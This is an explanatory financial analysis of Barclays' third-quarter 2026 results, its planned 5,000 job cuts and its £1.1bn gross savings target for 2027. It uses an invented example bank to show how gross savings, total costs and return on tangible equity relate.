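# Barclays' third-quarter 2026 results and the savings targets behind its 5,000 job cuts

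## What Barclays announced, and the plan it belongs to

On 22 October 2026 the British bank Barclays published its results for July to September. Pre-tax profit rose 12% from a year earlier to £2.3bn. The bank also said that its workforce would shrink by about 5,000, or roughly 5%, during the year, and that it would buy back a further £500m of its own shares (Ingham, 2026, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI*). On the results call, Anna Cross, the group finance director, forecast more than £1.1bn of gross efficiency savings in 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive*).

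Barclays had about 93,000 staff worldwide at the end of 2025, according to *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese news site DoNews. Its chief executive is C. S. Venkatakrishnan. Its five divisions include Barclays UK, the high-street bank, which offers mortgages, credit cards, savings accounts, and loans to smaller firms, and has included the supermarket chain Tesco's banking arm since November 2024. The UK Corporate Bank lends to larger British companies and takes their deposits. Private Bank and Wealth Management manages rich clients' money. The US Consumer Bank issues credit cards in partnership with American companies, including General Motors.

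The fifth division, the Investment Bank, advises companies, raises money for them and trades with large investors. It contributes more than any other division to quarterly swings in the group's results. At the end of 2025 it held 55% of the group's risk-weighted assets, a measure that gives more weight to riskier loans and trading positions. Its trading in fixed income, currencies and commodities (FICC) was the weak spot in the third quarter of 2026.

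Support functions such as technology, operations, finance and risk serve the divisions that deal with customers. Much of the cost-cutting falls on these functions. Banks often count staff as full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people who each work half a week count as one. News reports variously describe the 5,000 as jobs, headcount or full-time workforce, and these counts may differ slightly.

### How the figures fit together

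Barclays expects to spend only about £0.1bn less in 2027 than in 2026, despite £1.1bn of savings. An invented bank with small numbers, Alder Bank, shows how both figures can be right.

In its first year, Alder has income of £100m, which is the interest it collects on loans, less the interest it pays to savers, plus fees. Its total costs, everything it spends to operate, are £62m. It also takes an impairment charge of £8m, money it sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. This leaves a pre-tax profit of £30m (100 − 62 − 8). A real bank's pre-tax profit also includes any other gains and losses, such as a loss on selling a business. The cost-to-income ratio is total costs divided by total income, here 62%, and a lower ratio means a more efficient bank.

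In the second year, Alder's managers close some offices, switch off an old computer system and employ fewer people, which cuts £5m from the cost of doing last year's work. This £5m is Alder's gross efficiency savings, meaning cost reductions before counting inflation, business growth and new investment. Pay rises and higher prices then add £2m, serving more customers adds £1m, and new investment adds £1.5m. Total costs therefore fall from £62m to £61.5m (62 − 5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5), a drop of less than 1%, although gross savings were 8% of costs.

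| Alder Bank (invented), £m | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 104 |
| Total costs | 62 | 61.5 |
| Impairment charge | 8 | 8 |
| Pre-tax profit | 30 | 34.5 |
| Cost-to-income ratio | 62% | 59% |
| Return on tangible equity | 12.5% | 14.4% |

An outsider can check the £61.5m, because total costs go into the profit account. The £5m is harder to check, because it has no line in the accounts and depends on a judgement about what the bank would have spent otherwise. So a gross savings figure is best read as management's measure of effort, while shareholders bear the total costs.

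Timing also makes the comparison harder. Suppose that £0.5m of Alder's new investment is severance pay. Barclays calls one-off spending that lowers later costs, such as severance or closing premises, "structural cost actions". This spending counts towards total costs in the year it happens, but most of the benefit comes later, so a bank that makes large cuts in the autumn can report higher costs for that year.

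The last row of the table needs two more assumptions, that tax takes a quarter of Alder's profit and that its shareholders' equity averages £180m, leaving out intangibles such as goodwill (the premium a company has paid for businesses over the value of their assets). Return on tangible equity, or RoTE, is profit for shareholders divided by that equity. For a single quarter, a bank first scales the profit up to a yearly rate. Alder's RoTE in the first year is £22.5m divided by £180m, or 12.5%. If Alder pays out all its profit, so that its equity stays the same, RoTE rises to 14.4% in the second year. Most of that rise comes from higher income, which adds £4m of the extra £4.5m of pre-tax profit, while lower total costs add £0.5m.

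Share buybacks raise RoTE even if profit stays the same, because the money a bank spends on its own shares reduces the tangible equity that profit is divided by.

Consensus is the average of the forecasts that analysts submit before a company publishes its results. Barclays' third-quarter profit was 12% higher than a year before but below the consensus of about £2.4bn, so news reports could describe it as both a rise and a disappointment.

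Barclays has had quarters much like Alder's second year. In a speech to analysts in October 2024, Barclays (2024) reported £0.3bn of gross savings for the third quarter, but total costs were flat on the year before at £4.0bn. Without currency movements, they would have risen 2%. In its chart of the change in costs, Barclays set the savings against inflation, regulatory and control work, business growth and investment, and counted structural cost actions as investment.

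### The February 2024 plan and its record

The savings target for 2027 follows an earlier programme. Barclays cut 5,000 jobs in 2023, as Fortune (2024) reported, and took cost-cutting measures in the last quarter of that year. In February 2024 it set out a three-year plan, running to the end of 2026, that called for about £2bn of gross efficiency savings, half of it in 2024. By 2026 the bank wanted income of about £30bn, a cost-to-income ratio in the high 50s and a RoTE above 12%. It also promised shareholders at least £10bn in dividends and buybacks over the three years.

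Barclays has delivered the gross savings it promised, somewhat faster than planned. It had saved £0.7bn by September 2024. Savings of £180m in the third quarter of 2025, reported in Edison Group's *Sparks commentary*, took it to its £500m target for that year one quarter early. Barclays (2025) told analysts that the total since theGBP plan began was then £1.5bn. It finished 2025 with savings of £0.7bn for the year and £1.7bn since the start of the plan, according to its *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That implies £1.0bn for 2024, exactly the target, and leaves £0.3bn to find in 2026.

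Total costs still rose by £1bn in 2025, to £17.7bn, even though the bank beat its savings target by £200m. Cross attributed nearly half of the increase to owning Tesco Bank for a full year. The bank also brought some investment forward, and its structural cost actions were near the top of a planned range of £200m to £300m. A £235m motor finance provision and about £50m of one-off items in the fourth quarter added to costs. By Barclays' own count, it saved £0.7bn, so costs would otherwise have risen by about £1.7bn. That is a fair defence of the programme, but outsiders cannot check the savings figure.

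Barclays' spending is also higher than the bank once expected. In October 2025 its guidance for 2026 was about £17bn of operating expenses on £30bn of income, according to Zacks, an investment research firm. A year later Barclays expected total costs of about £18.5bn. Income had also exceeded its forecast, and in February 2026 the bank raised its estimate for the year to about £31bn. The plan's cost target is a ratio of costs to income, so a bank can spend well over its original budget and still meet such a target if its income rises enough.

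Group return on tangible equity (RoTE) rose from 10.5% in 2024 to 11.3% in 2025. All five divisions reached double digits in 2025, but some were closer than others to their targets under the plan.

| Division | RoTE in 2025 | Target for 2026, set in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays UK | 20.7% | High teens |
| UK Corporate Bank | 18.9% | High teens |
| Private Bank and Wealth Management | 26.3% | Above 25% |
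| Investment Bank | 10.6% | In line with the group |
| US Consumer Bank | 11.0% | In line with the group |
| Group | 11.3% | Above 12% |

The three British businesses were at or above their targets a year early. The Investment Bank and the US Consumer Bank were not, and the Investment Bank is large enough to hold back the whole group. Barclays has responded partly by reducing the Investment Bank's share of the group. The 2024 plan aimed to cut it to about half of risk-weighted assets by 2026. In February 2026, Venkatakrishnan said the share would be in the mid-50s that year and would reach about 50% only in 2028, and he blamed delays to expected regulatory changes.

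Payments to shareholders are closer to schedule. Barclays distributed £3bn for 2024 and £3.7bn for 2025, a total of £6.7bn, so it must distribute at least £3.3bn for 2026 to keep its promise. October's £500m buyback is part of the 2026 amount.

### A second plan before the first had ended

On 10 February 2026, Barclays presented a new three-year plan to 2028 with its 2025 results, replacing its 2026 targets early. Venkatakrishnan described the plan as the third of four stages. In the first, from 2021 to 2023, the bank steadied its finances and tightly controlled the capital in the Investment Bank. The second was the February 2024 plan. The third is meant to lift RoTE above 14% by 2028, and the fourth is meant to keep returns higher permanently after that.

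The new plan differs from the old one mainly in how much it spends. Venkatakrishnan said that Barclays would double its investment and put the money into modernising its technology, especially cloud computing, shared data platforms and AI. Before it can make much use of AI, he said, the bank has to standardise its data and align its systems and processes. This work is expensive, and gross savings pay for a good part of it, so they will not all go to profit. According to Libre Mercado's *Barclays gana un 17% más hasta septiembre* (2026), Barclays' October results described the job reductions as a structural reduction of the cost base that would create capacity to invest.

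The two plans overlap in 2026, the last year of the older plan and the first of the newer one. The older plan's £2bn target ends that year. The £1.1bn forecast for 2027 is a separate amount under the newer plan and does not make up a shortfall in the older one. In October, with one quarter of the older plan left, Venkatakrishnan said the bank had met or was on course to meet all its group targets for 2026. He may well be right about the main group measures, but the smaller Investment Bank he had wanted by then is now an aim for 2028.

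In July 2026 Barclays said it would take further cost actions later in the year to give itself flexibility from 2027. In October it said it had spent £201m on structural cost actions in the third quarter and planned to spend about £300m more in the fourth, Libre Mercado reported. The fourth-quarter amount alone is about what Barclays spent on such actions in all of 2025. Cross told reporters that 1,000 roles had already gone and that the rest would go by the end of the year, according to Business Standard's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026). If Barclays keeps to that timetable, most of the severance costs should fall in 2026, and 2027 will be the first full year without wages for those roles.

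## The third-quarter profit: what rose and what fell short of forecasts

Barclays' income rose 3% to just under £7.4bn in the third quarter of 2026, and profit for shareholders rose 13% to £1.65bn, according to onvista's *Barclays steigert Gewinn weniger als gedacht* (2026). Pre-tax profit rose 12% to £2.322bn.

| £m | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change | Consensus for Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 7,167 | 7,370 | +3% | 7,620 |
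| Total costs and impairment, less other gains | 5,090 | 5,048 | −1% | 5,180 |
| Pre-tax profit | 2,077 | 2,322 | +12% | 2,440 |

The 2025 figures are from Barclays' *Q3 2025 Results Announcement* (2025), and the forecasts are from 杨. The middle row is income minus pre-tax profit, so it is only as exact as the rounded income figures.

Barclays published its consensus document for the quarter on 16 October. *Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings* (Norman, 2026) links to that document and gives consensus forecasts of £2.4bn for pre-tax profit and £3.3bn for the Investment Bank's income. 杨's more precise figures, £2.44bn and £3.32bn, round to the same amounts. Norman calls the forecast an "internal consensus", but the numbers come from outside analysts.

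Income was about £250m below the consensus forecast, but pre-tax profit was only about £120m below, so costs and impairment together must have been about £130m lower than analysts expected. Net interest income, the interest Barclays collects less the interest it pays, matched the forecast of £3.91bn. The whole income shortfall therefore came from trading, fees and other income, and about three-quarters of it (£190m) was in the Investment Bank.

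### The Investment Bank: a fifth too low and a fifth too high

The Investment Bank's income grew by about 1%, to £3.13bn. Its two trading businesses moved sharply in opposite directions.

| Investment Bank income, £m | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change | Consensus for Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICC | 1,256 | 1,012 | −19% | 1,280 |
| Equities | 689 | 1,010 | +47% | 842 |
| Fees for advice and raising money | 646 | 656 | +2% | 661 |
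| International Corporate Bank | 492 | about 450 | −8% | about 540 |
| Total | 3,083 | 3,130 | about +1% | 3,320 |

FICC traders earn much of their income from the gap between buying and selling prices, so they earn less when clients trade less. Norman attributes the fall to lower client activity in rates (government bonds and interest-rate contracts) and credit (company debt) and, more vaguely, to "macroeconomic headwinds". Analysts had expected FICC income to rise slightly, but it was 21% below their forecast.

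Equities income was 20% above forecast. Norman links the jump to volatile markets during the US-Iran war, which also lifted share trading at the big Wall Street banks. But Barclays' equities income had already risen about 45% in the second quarter, which Anna Cross credited to equity derivatives and prime financing, mainly lending to hedge funds, in the bank's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). American banks' equities income grew 68% that quarter, according to AJ Bell's *Barclays quarterly profit beats hopes but higher costs peg back shares*. Barclays has been trying to make the Investment Bank less dependent on FICC, and by that measure the third quarter was a success, since equities supplied 32% of the division's income, up from 22% a year earlier. It is less clear how much of this will last once markets calm down.

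Together, the two trading businesses earned £77m (4%) more than a year earlier. But they missed their combined forecast by about £100m, because FICC fell short of its forecast by more than equities exceeded its own.

Almost none of the remaining £85m or so of the Investment Bank's £190m miss came from fees. The likely source is the International Corporate Bank, which lends to large companies and handles their deposits and payments. The table's figures for it are the total minus the other lines, assuming Barclays still divides the Investment Bank as it did in 2025. They are approximate, partly because not every analyst forecasts every line, but they suggest that bond trading alone doesn't explain the miss. The International Corporate Bank's corporate lending can be erratic. It lost £21m in the third quarter of 2024 and earned £68m a year later. Barclays still counts the International Corporate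 Bank among its steadier sources of income, so a fall there would matter more than a poor quarter in bond trading.

### The other four divisions

Group income outside the Investment Bank rose by about £155m, or nearly 4%. Every division except the US Consumer Bank increased its income, according to *Barclays Q3 Results Rise, To Buy Back £500 Mln Shares* (2026), and onvista describes wealth management and the British retail and corporate businesses as the strongest.

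In the third quarter of 2025, Barclays UK had income of £2,253m, the UK Corporate Bank £522m, and Private Bank and Wealth Management £335m, a total of £3,110m. If income at the US Consumer Bank and head office did not change, these three divisions produced the whole £155m increase and grew by about 5%. That is much slower than their 14% growth a year earlier, but the purchase of Tesco Bank in late 2024 raised the earlier figure. The 2026 comparison includes Tesco Bank in both years, so it is a better guide to how fast the British businesses are growing.

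Much of that growth is predictable. Customers leave large sums in current accounts that pay little or no interest, and Barclays uses long-term contracts to earn a fixed rate on this money. As contracts from the years of very low interest rates expire, the bank replaces them at higher rates. Cross said in July that this arrangement, the structural hedge, accounted for about 45% of the group's net interest income in the second quarter. Barclays' plans assume a 3.5% rate on new contracts, below the market rate of 4.3% in that quarter. Lending was also growing, by 5% a year across the UK and by 12% at the UK Corporate Bank.

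The hedge also helps to explain why analysts forecast net interest income so accurately and trading income so badly.

The US Consumer Bank had income of £941m in the third quarter of 2025. In April 2026 it ended its credit card partnership with American Airlines, which removed about $6.5bn of card balances. In May it bought Best Egg, which makes personal loans and sells most of them to investors. The General Motors cards, which Barclays acquired on 22 August 2025, contributed for the full quarter in 2026 but for less than six weeks of the same quarter in 2025. In July Cross had warned that the division's quarterly income might not return to its first-quarter level during 2026, because higher interest rates had reduced what investors would pay for loans like Best Egg's. Flat income was therefore not very surprising, but it is a little disappointing given that the division had two newly bought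 businesses to offset the lost partnership.

### Costs and loan losses

Total costs and impairment together came to about £5.05bn, slightly less than a year earlier. Onvista reported that impairment fell, so it was below the £632m of the third quarter of 2025. If other gains were negligible, total costs were at least £4.42bn.

Total costs were more likely about £4.5bn. If the impairment charge was the same as the second quarter's £571m, total costs were about £4.48bn and the cost-to-income ratio was about 61%, compared with £4.50bn and 63% a year earlier.

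This comparison makes cost control look better than it was, because the 2025 figure includes a £235m motor finance charge. Without the charge, total costs in 2025 were £4.26bn, so on the same assumption the bank's other costs rose by about £215m, or 5%, while income rose 3%. Higher structural cost actions probably account for more than half of the increase. Analysts knew this spending was coming, because Barclays had said in July that it might spend up to £500m on such actions in the second half.

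Impairment also compares well with the third quarter of 2025 partly because two items raised that quarter's charge. About £110m related to a single Investment Bank borrower. Another £65m came from buying the General Motors cards, because accounting rules require a bank to set money aside for expected losses as soon as it acquires loans. Without those two items, the 2025 charge would have been about £457m, so a lower charge in 2026 is weak evidence that borrowers are in better shape.

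### How much of the 12% is growth?

The motor finance charge matters most here. In October 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority proposed that lenders compensate customers over commission arrangements on car loans going back to April 2007. In response, Barclays raised its provision from £90m to £325m, adding £235m to its costs for the third quarter of 2025. The bank had stopped making car loans in late 2019, so the charge did not reflect its performance in 2025.

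Adding the £235m back raises pre-tax profit for the 2025 quarter from £2,077m to £2,312m. Profit in the 2026 quarter was £10m, or 0.4%, higher than this adjusted figure.

Shareholders' profit also rose little, if at all, once the charge is added back. The 13% rise shrinks to about 1% if Barclays received tax relief on the charge at 25%, and becomes a small fall if it received none.

For a fair comparison, the £201m of structural cost actions in 2026 needs the same kind of adjustment. Cross put this spending at about £300m for the whole of 2025, an average of £75m a quarter. If the third quarter of 2025 matched that average, adjusted profit rose 5.7%, from £2,387m in 2025 to £2,523m in 2026.

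| Pre-tax profit, £m | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 2,077 | 2,322 | +11.8% |
| Without the motor finance charge | 2,312 | 2,322 | +0.4% |
| Also without structural cost actions (£75m assumed for 2025) | 2,387 | 2,523 | +5.7% |
| Also without the two unusual loan-loss items of 2025 | 2,562 | 2,523 | −1.5% |

The 5.7% rise depends heavily on the assumption that Barclays spent £75m on these actions in the third quarter of 2025. The rise would be 9.1% if it had spent nothing, and 2.5% if it had spent £150m, half the year's total.

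There is also a case against excluding structural cost actions at all. Barclays spent about £300m on them in 2024 and expects to spend roughly twice that in 2026. A cost that recurs every year is part of running the bank, even if the amount varies. Leaving it out helps show how the businesses performed apart from management's decision to bring this spending forward, but shareholders have still paid for it.

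The last row of the table is the least reliable because large borrowers do default from time to time, and excluding bad loans makes any lender look better. The row also excludes two items from 2025 without a check for similar ones in 2026. Another possible adjustment is for changes to how Barclays pays investment bankers, which AJ Bell said were due to add up to £150m to costs in the second half of 2026. If half of that fell in the third quarter, excluding it would add about three percentage points to growth.

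The 12% rise in reported profit is correct, but it is mostly due to how bad the 2025 quarter was. A more sensible estimate of growth is between zero and 6%. Unadjusted figures from 2024 support this. Pre-tax profit was £2,232m in the third quarter of that year, so it grew only 4% in two years, while income grew 13%, partly because Barclays bought Tesco Bank. Higher costs and loan losses offset nearly all of the extra income.

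Profit growth also slowed from the second quarter, when pre-tax profit rose by more than 30% from a year earlier, to £3.3bn. A $225m gain on the sale of the American Airlines cards contributed to that increase.

### The 17% figure

Some reports give a rise of about 17%, which is the increase in shareholders' profit over the first nine months of 2026. Libre Mercado labels it correctly. The headline of *Чистая прибыль Barclays за III квартал выросла на 17,2%* (2026), a report by the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ, wrongly gives 17.2% as the third-quarter increase, although the article says the profit of £5.837bn is for three quarters. Barclays earned £4.980bn in the same nine months of 2025, which confirms that 17.2% is the nine-month increase. Subtracting the third quarter from each nine-month total shows that shareholders' profit rose about 19% in the first half, compared with 13% in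 the third quarter.

杨's headline contains a different slip. It describes £7.37bn as Barclays' total profit, when that was its income.

### Return on equity and capital

Return on tangible equity was about 11.6% in the third quarter, up from 10.6% a year earlier. The 11.6% is an estimate based on figures Barclays gave in July. Tangible equity was then 423p a share, and an £800m dividend at 5.9p a share implies about 13.6 billion shares, or about £57bn of tangible equity. The quarter's £1.65bn profit, annualised, is 11.6% of that.

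This is below the bank's target of more than 12% for the year, but the return in the first half was 14.8%. On the same £57bn, a 12% return for 2026 requires a profit of about £6.8bn. Barclays had made £5.8bn by the end of September, so it needs only about £1bn in the fourth quarter. Analysts expected a return of 12.5% for the year.

The main measure of a bank's financial strength is its common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which divides ordinary shareholders' capital, after certain deductions, by risk-weighted assets. Barclays aims for 13% to 14%. The ratio was 14.3% at the end of June, or 14.0% after allowing for the £1bn buyback announced in July. With risk-weighted assets of about £365bn, the third quarter's profit adds about 0.45 percentage points to the ratio before dividends, and October's £500m buyback subtracts about 0.14. Barclays could therefore pay for the new buyback out of the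 quarter's profit, even though that profit was lower than analysts had hoped. Barclays' *Q3 2026 Pillar 3 Report* (2026), released the same day, gives a lower ratio of 12.4%, but that figure is for the subsidiary Barclays Bank PLC, not the whole group.

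## The £1.1 billion savings target and what it does to total costs

Barclays expects gross efficiency savings of more than £1.1bn in 2027. EconoTimes reports that the bank had delivered about £0.7bn a year over the previous two years, so savings would rise by at least £0.4bn, or 57%. Those two years must be 2025 and 2026, because savings in 2024 were £1.0bn. Part of the 2026 figure was also an estimate, because the year had ten weeks left when Cross gave the forecast.

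Each year's figure covers new savings only. Under the older programme, Barclays added £1.0bn for 2024 to £0.7bn for 2025 and reported a total of £1.7bn, which would have double-counted any 2024 savings included in the 2025 figure. So the £1.1bn is what the bank expects to cut from its 2026 costs, in addition to everything it had saved before. That is about 6% of total costs in 2026, compared with about 4% in 2025.

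A saving still lowers costs in the years after Barclays has counted it. Suppose Barclays closes an office in January 2027 that costs £1m a year to run. It counts a saving of £1m in 2027 and nothing in 2028, but in both years it pays £1m less than if it had kept the office open. If it closes the office in July instead, it counts half of the saving in 2027 and the other half in 2028.

### Did October raise the three-year total?

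The February 2026 plan called for about £2bn of gross savings over 2026 to 2028, including £0.2bn from Tesco Bank. The savings were to be spread roughly evenly, at just under £0.7bn a year, the same pace as in 2025. In October Norman gave the three-year target as "over £2bn" of total cost efficiency savings, without the word "gross". Barclays does not plan to spend £2bn less by 2028, although a reader could easily take that from his wording.

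If Barclays saves £0.7bn in 2026 and £1.1bn in 2027, it will have saved £1.8bn with a year of the plan left. The three-year total will then depend on savings in 2028, for which the bank has given no separate figure.

| Gross savings, £bn | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February plan, spread evenly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| October, if savings only come earlier | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
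| October, if 2028 keeps the old pace | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The rows for October are calculated from the two annual figures and are not Barclays' forecasts. The first row does not add up exactly because of rounding.

Barclays' own explanation suggests that it is bringing savings forward. In July, the bank said that strong first-half profits gave it room to take more cost actions later in the year, according to AllMind's transcript, *Q2 2026 Barclays Bank PLC Earnings Call* (2026). It said the plans made it more confident of meeting its existing target of a return on tangible equity above 14% in 2028. If Barclays had found an extra £0.5bn of lasting savings, it would probably have raised that target, or at least given a figure for the new total.

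Experience with the older plan suggests otherwise. At a JPMorgan conference in November 2024, Barclays (2024) said it had deliberately put half of that plan's £2bn of savings into the first year and would then "go again" in 2025 and 2026. Savings in 2025 beat the target by £0.2bn, and with £0.7bn in 2026 the older plan would finish at about £2.4bn. Early savings did not leave Barclays short of things to cut later. It would also be odd for savings to fall to only £0.2bn in 2028, just as the new technology is supposed to start producing benefits.

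So in October Barclays mainly brought savings forward. The total will quite likely exceed £2bn, perhaps by several hundred million pounds, but by saying only "over £2bn", Barclays has committed to almost nothing beyond what it promised in February.

The two plans' savings for 2024 to 2028 come to £3.7bn, with £1.7bn in 2024 and 2025 and £2bn from 2026 to 2028. Adding the older plan's £2bn to the newer plan's £2bn gives £4bn, but this counts 2026 twice.

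### From £1.1bn of savings to a £0.1bn fall in costs

Barclays forecasts total costs of about £18.5bn in 2026 and £18.4bn in 2027. Taking the £1.1bn of savings off the 2026 figure leaves £17.4bn, so other costs must rise by about £1.0bn to reach the 2027 forecast. If the bank has rounded both totals to the nearest £0.1bn, total costs could fall by anything from nearly zero to £0.2bn in 2027.

The same sum for earlier years shows how much cost Barclays usually adds while it is saving.

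| £bn | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs in the year before | 16.7 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Gross savings | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Change in one-off items and structural cost actions | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Other increases | +1.4 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Total costs | 17.7 | 18.5 | 18.4 |

The row for one-off items relies on some assumptions. The motor finance charge and other one-off items of 2025, about £0.3bn together, drop out in 2026, but a rise in structural cost actions from about £0.3bn to about £0.6bn offsets this. For 2027 the table assumes that structural cost actions return to £0.3bn, their level in both 2024 and 2025. It makes no allowance for one-off items in 2024. "Other increases" is the remainder.

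On these assumptions, spending on structural cost actions, such as severance, falls by about £0.3bn in 2027, which is more than the forecast fall in total costs. Excluding that spending, costs would rise from £17.9bn in 2026 to £18.1bn in 2027. They would stay flat only if about £0.5bn of the 2027 total went on structural cost actions, nearly as much as in 2026. That is possible, but Barclays has described its late-2026 spending as a step taken early, so a return to something like the usual level is more likely.

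The bank's everyday spending will probably still grow in 2027, but only by about 1%. In 2026 it rises by about £0.8bn, or nearly 5%, excluding one-off items from 2025. Larger savings account for most of the slowdown.

The other increases barely slow down, and they may be more worrying than the table suggests. Owning Tesco Bank for a full year accounted for nearly £0.5bn of them in 2025, leaving a little over £0.9bn. Barclays has no purchase of that size to absorb in 2026 or 2027, yet the other increases are about £1.5bn and £1.3bn. Compared with 2025 excluding Tesco Bank, that is an unexplained extra £0.6bn or so in 2026 and £0.4bn in 2027.

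The doubling of investment announced in February is the most likely explanation. When a bank builds software, accounting rules often let it spread the cost over the years it uses the software. Some of what Barclays spends on technology in 2026 will therefore reduce its profit in 2027 and later, even if it has stopped spending on those projects by then.

Inflation is the steadiest of the increases. A 3% rise in pay and prices would add about £0.5bn to running costs of £17.9bn. That would leave roughly £0.8bn of the £1.3bn for investment, growth, regulatory work and acquisitions.

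Growth adds costs because serving more customers takes more staff and systems, and because bonuses tend to rise with income. Shareholders should not mind most of this. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, the UK Corporate Bank's costs rose 8% while its income rose 18%, and Cross attributed the higher costs to faster investment, according to StatementDog's *Barclays PLC (BCS) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the February results call on a Taiwanese investment site. A gross savings programme that funded similar growth in many more divisions would be a good one, even if total costs never fell.

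Best Egg will add only about four months of extra costs in 2027, because Barclays bought it in May 2026 and already bears its costs for roughly eight months of that year. The American Airlines card partnership ended in April 2026, so 2027 will not include the few months of costs that business added in 2026. These two changes may largely cancel out.

Changes to how Barclays pays its investment bankers could add as much as £150m to costs in the second half of 2026. If this cost is temporary, it will also disappear in 2027, and other increases would have to be closer to £1.5bn than £1.3bn to reach the same total. If it is permanent, it will raise costs further in 2027 because it will apply for the full year.

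Exchange-rate changes could easily outweigh the forecast fall in costs. Barclays has large American businesses, and Cross told analysts in February that a weaker dollar had reduced the bank's reported costs along with its income. If a quarter of total costs were in dollars, a 5% rise in the dollar would add about £0.2bn, twice the fall Barclays expects. It would also raise income from the US, so profit would change by much less. Anyone checking the £18.4bn figure in early 2028 will need to account for changes in the dollar.

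In February, Barclays told bond investors to expect modest cost growth over the three years, helped by efficiency savings and the end of 2025's one-off costs, according to StatementDog. The forecasts fit this over 2026 and 2027 together, with total costs rising 4.5% in 2026 and falling 0.5% in 2027, an average increase of about 2% a year. But the 2026 increase isn't modest on its own, because Barclays replaced the one-off costs of 2025 with new ones.

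Without the savings, total costs would on paper rise by more than 5% to £19.5bn in 2027, instead of falling slightly to £18.4bn. With savings at the old pace of £0.7bn a year, £0.4bn below the new target, costs would rise by 1.6% to about £18.8bn.

These alternatives are a little unfair to the bank because they assume its other spending would stay the same. Barclays wants the savings partly to pay for investment, so if it saved less, it would presumably invest less too. Equally, if it saves more than £1.1bn, the extra may not reach shareholders as lower costs.

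Hitting the savings target did very little to keep Barclays' total costs near the October 2025 guidance reported by Zacks. Compared with that guidance, the bank is now on course for about £0.4bn more in savings but also £1.5bn more in total costs, so other spending has exceeded the original expectation by about £1.9bn. Tesco Bank, higher income and a deliberate choice to invest explain much of the extra spending, and profits have still grown.

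### What Barclays pays for the savings

Barclays spent £201m on structural cost actions in the third quarter and plans to spend about £300m in the fourth, for a total of about £500m. Business Standard describes the third-quarter spending as part of a longer-term plan to cut expenses such as staff costs by using more technology. *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026) gives the quarter's cost-to-income ratio as 62%, which implies total costs of about £4.6bn. An estimate based on the second quarter's loan losses would be slightly lower. The third-quarter spending on structural cost actions was about 4% of total costs.

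Barclays' payback period, the time its savings take to cover the cost of achieving them, depends heavily on which spending and savings one counts.

| Spending | Annual savings | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| £501m in the second half of 2026 | £1.1bn, the whole 2027 target | 5.5 months |
| £501m in the second half of 2026 | £0.4bn, the increase over the old pace | 15 months |
| £0.3bn, the amount above a usual year | £0.4bn, the increase over the old pace | 9 months |

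The payback period of 5.5 months is unrealistically short. The calculation attributes everything Barclays saves in 2027 to the severance and closures of late 2026, including savings it would have made anyway. It also leaves out spending on technology. Norman reported that Venkatakrishnan said the job cuts resulted from investments the bank had made over a number of years, and the £501m doesn't include those investments. Removing a developer's post may cost about £100,000, but that excludes what the bank has already paid for the tools that let the remaining developers do the work.

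The 15-month payback figure is too harsh because it counts all £501m of spending against the extra £0.4bn of savings. Barclays usually spends about £300m a year on structural cost actions, and that spending supported the old pace of £0.7bn.

The nine-month figure is the most sensible of the three because it compares extra spending with extra savings. It still leaves out investment in technology, and it depends on all the extra savings coming from the extra spending. Nine to 15 months is a fair estimate for the severance and closures alone. Even 15 months is a good return, since the savings should last for years.

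Using the £0.1bn fall in total costs instead would wrongly give a payback of five years, because that figure also reflects inflation and the purchase of a personal lender, neither of which severance causes. But shareholders have no date for when total costs will fall by £501m, which is a separate question from when the cuts will pay for themselves.

The timing of the spending also makes 2027 costs look better compared with 2026. Barclays used unexpectedly strong profits in the first half of 2026 to pay for cuts that it might otherwise have made in 2027, which raises costs in the first year and lowers them in the second. This is a reasonable way to run a bank, and Barclays gave notice of it in July, but it means that one year of flat costs is not much evidence that cost growth is under control. A better test will be whether total costs stay near £18.4bn in 2028, when the year-on-year comparison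 will no longer benefit from a large drop in severance costs.

### How much 5,000 jobs can explain

Dividing £1.1bn by 5,000 gives £220,000 a post. This is far more than Barclays pays a typical employee.

Barclays' total costs in 2025 were £17.7bn, or about £190,000 for each of its roughly 93,000 staff. That includes buildings, computers, suppliers and the motor finance charge as well as pay. Pay and benefits usually make up a little over half of a large bank's costs. At 55%, Barclays' average staff cost would be about £105,000, including bonuses, pensions and employer's taxes. Very large pay packages for some investment bankers raise this average, so many of the posts Barclays is cutting probably cost less.

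| Assumed cost of a post | Annual saving from 5,000 posts | Share of £1.1bn |
|---|---|---|
| £70,000 | £350m | 32% |
| £105,000 | £525m | 48% |
| £190,000 | £950m | 86% |
| £220,000 | £1,100m | 100% |

Cutting 5,000 jobs would not meet the whole £1.1 billion savings target, even if each departure removed an average share of all the bank's costs. The cuts could plausibly deliver a third of the target, and about half is a generous estimate.

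The timing of the cuts reduces the share again. About 1,000 posts went in the first half of 2026, so Barclays already gets most of a year's saving from them that year. The other 4,000 were due to go between July and December. If departures are spread evenly within each half, the extra saving in 2027 compared with 2026 equals the full-year cost of about 3,250 posts, or about £340m at £105,000 each. If all 4,000 later departures happen at the end of December, the extra saving rises to about £450m. New savings from these jobs in 2027 would therefore be roughly 31% to 41% of the target.

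This range is close to the £0.4bn increase over the old pace. A plausible explanation is that Barclays was already saving about £0.7bn a year from many sources, and a large round of job cuts in late 2026 adds most of the rest. The match doesn't prove this, because the old pace must have included some job losses and the assumed cost of a post could easily be wrong by a quarter.

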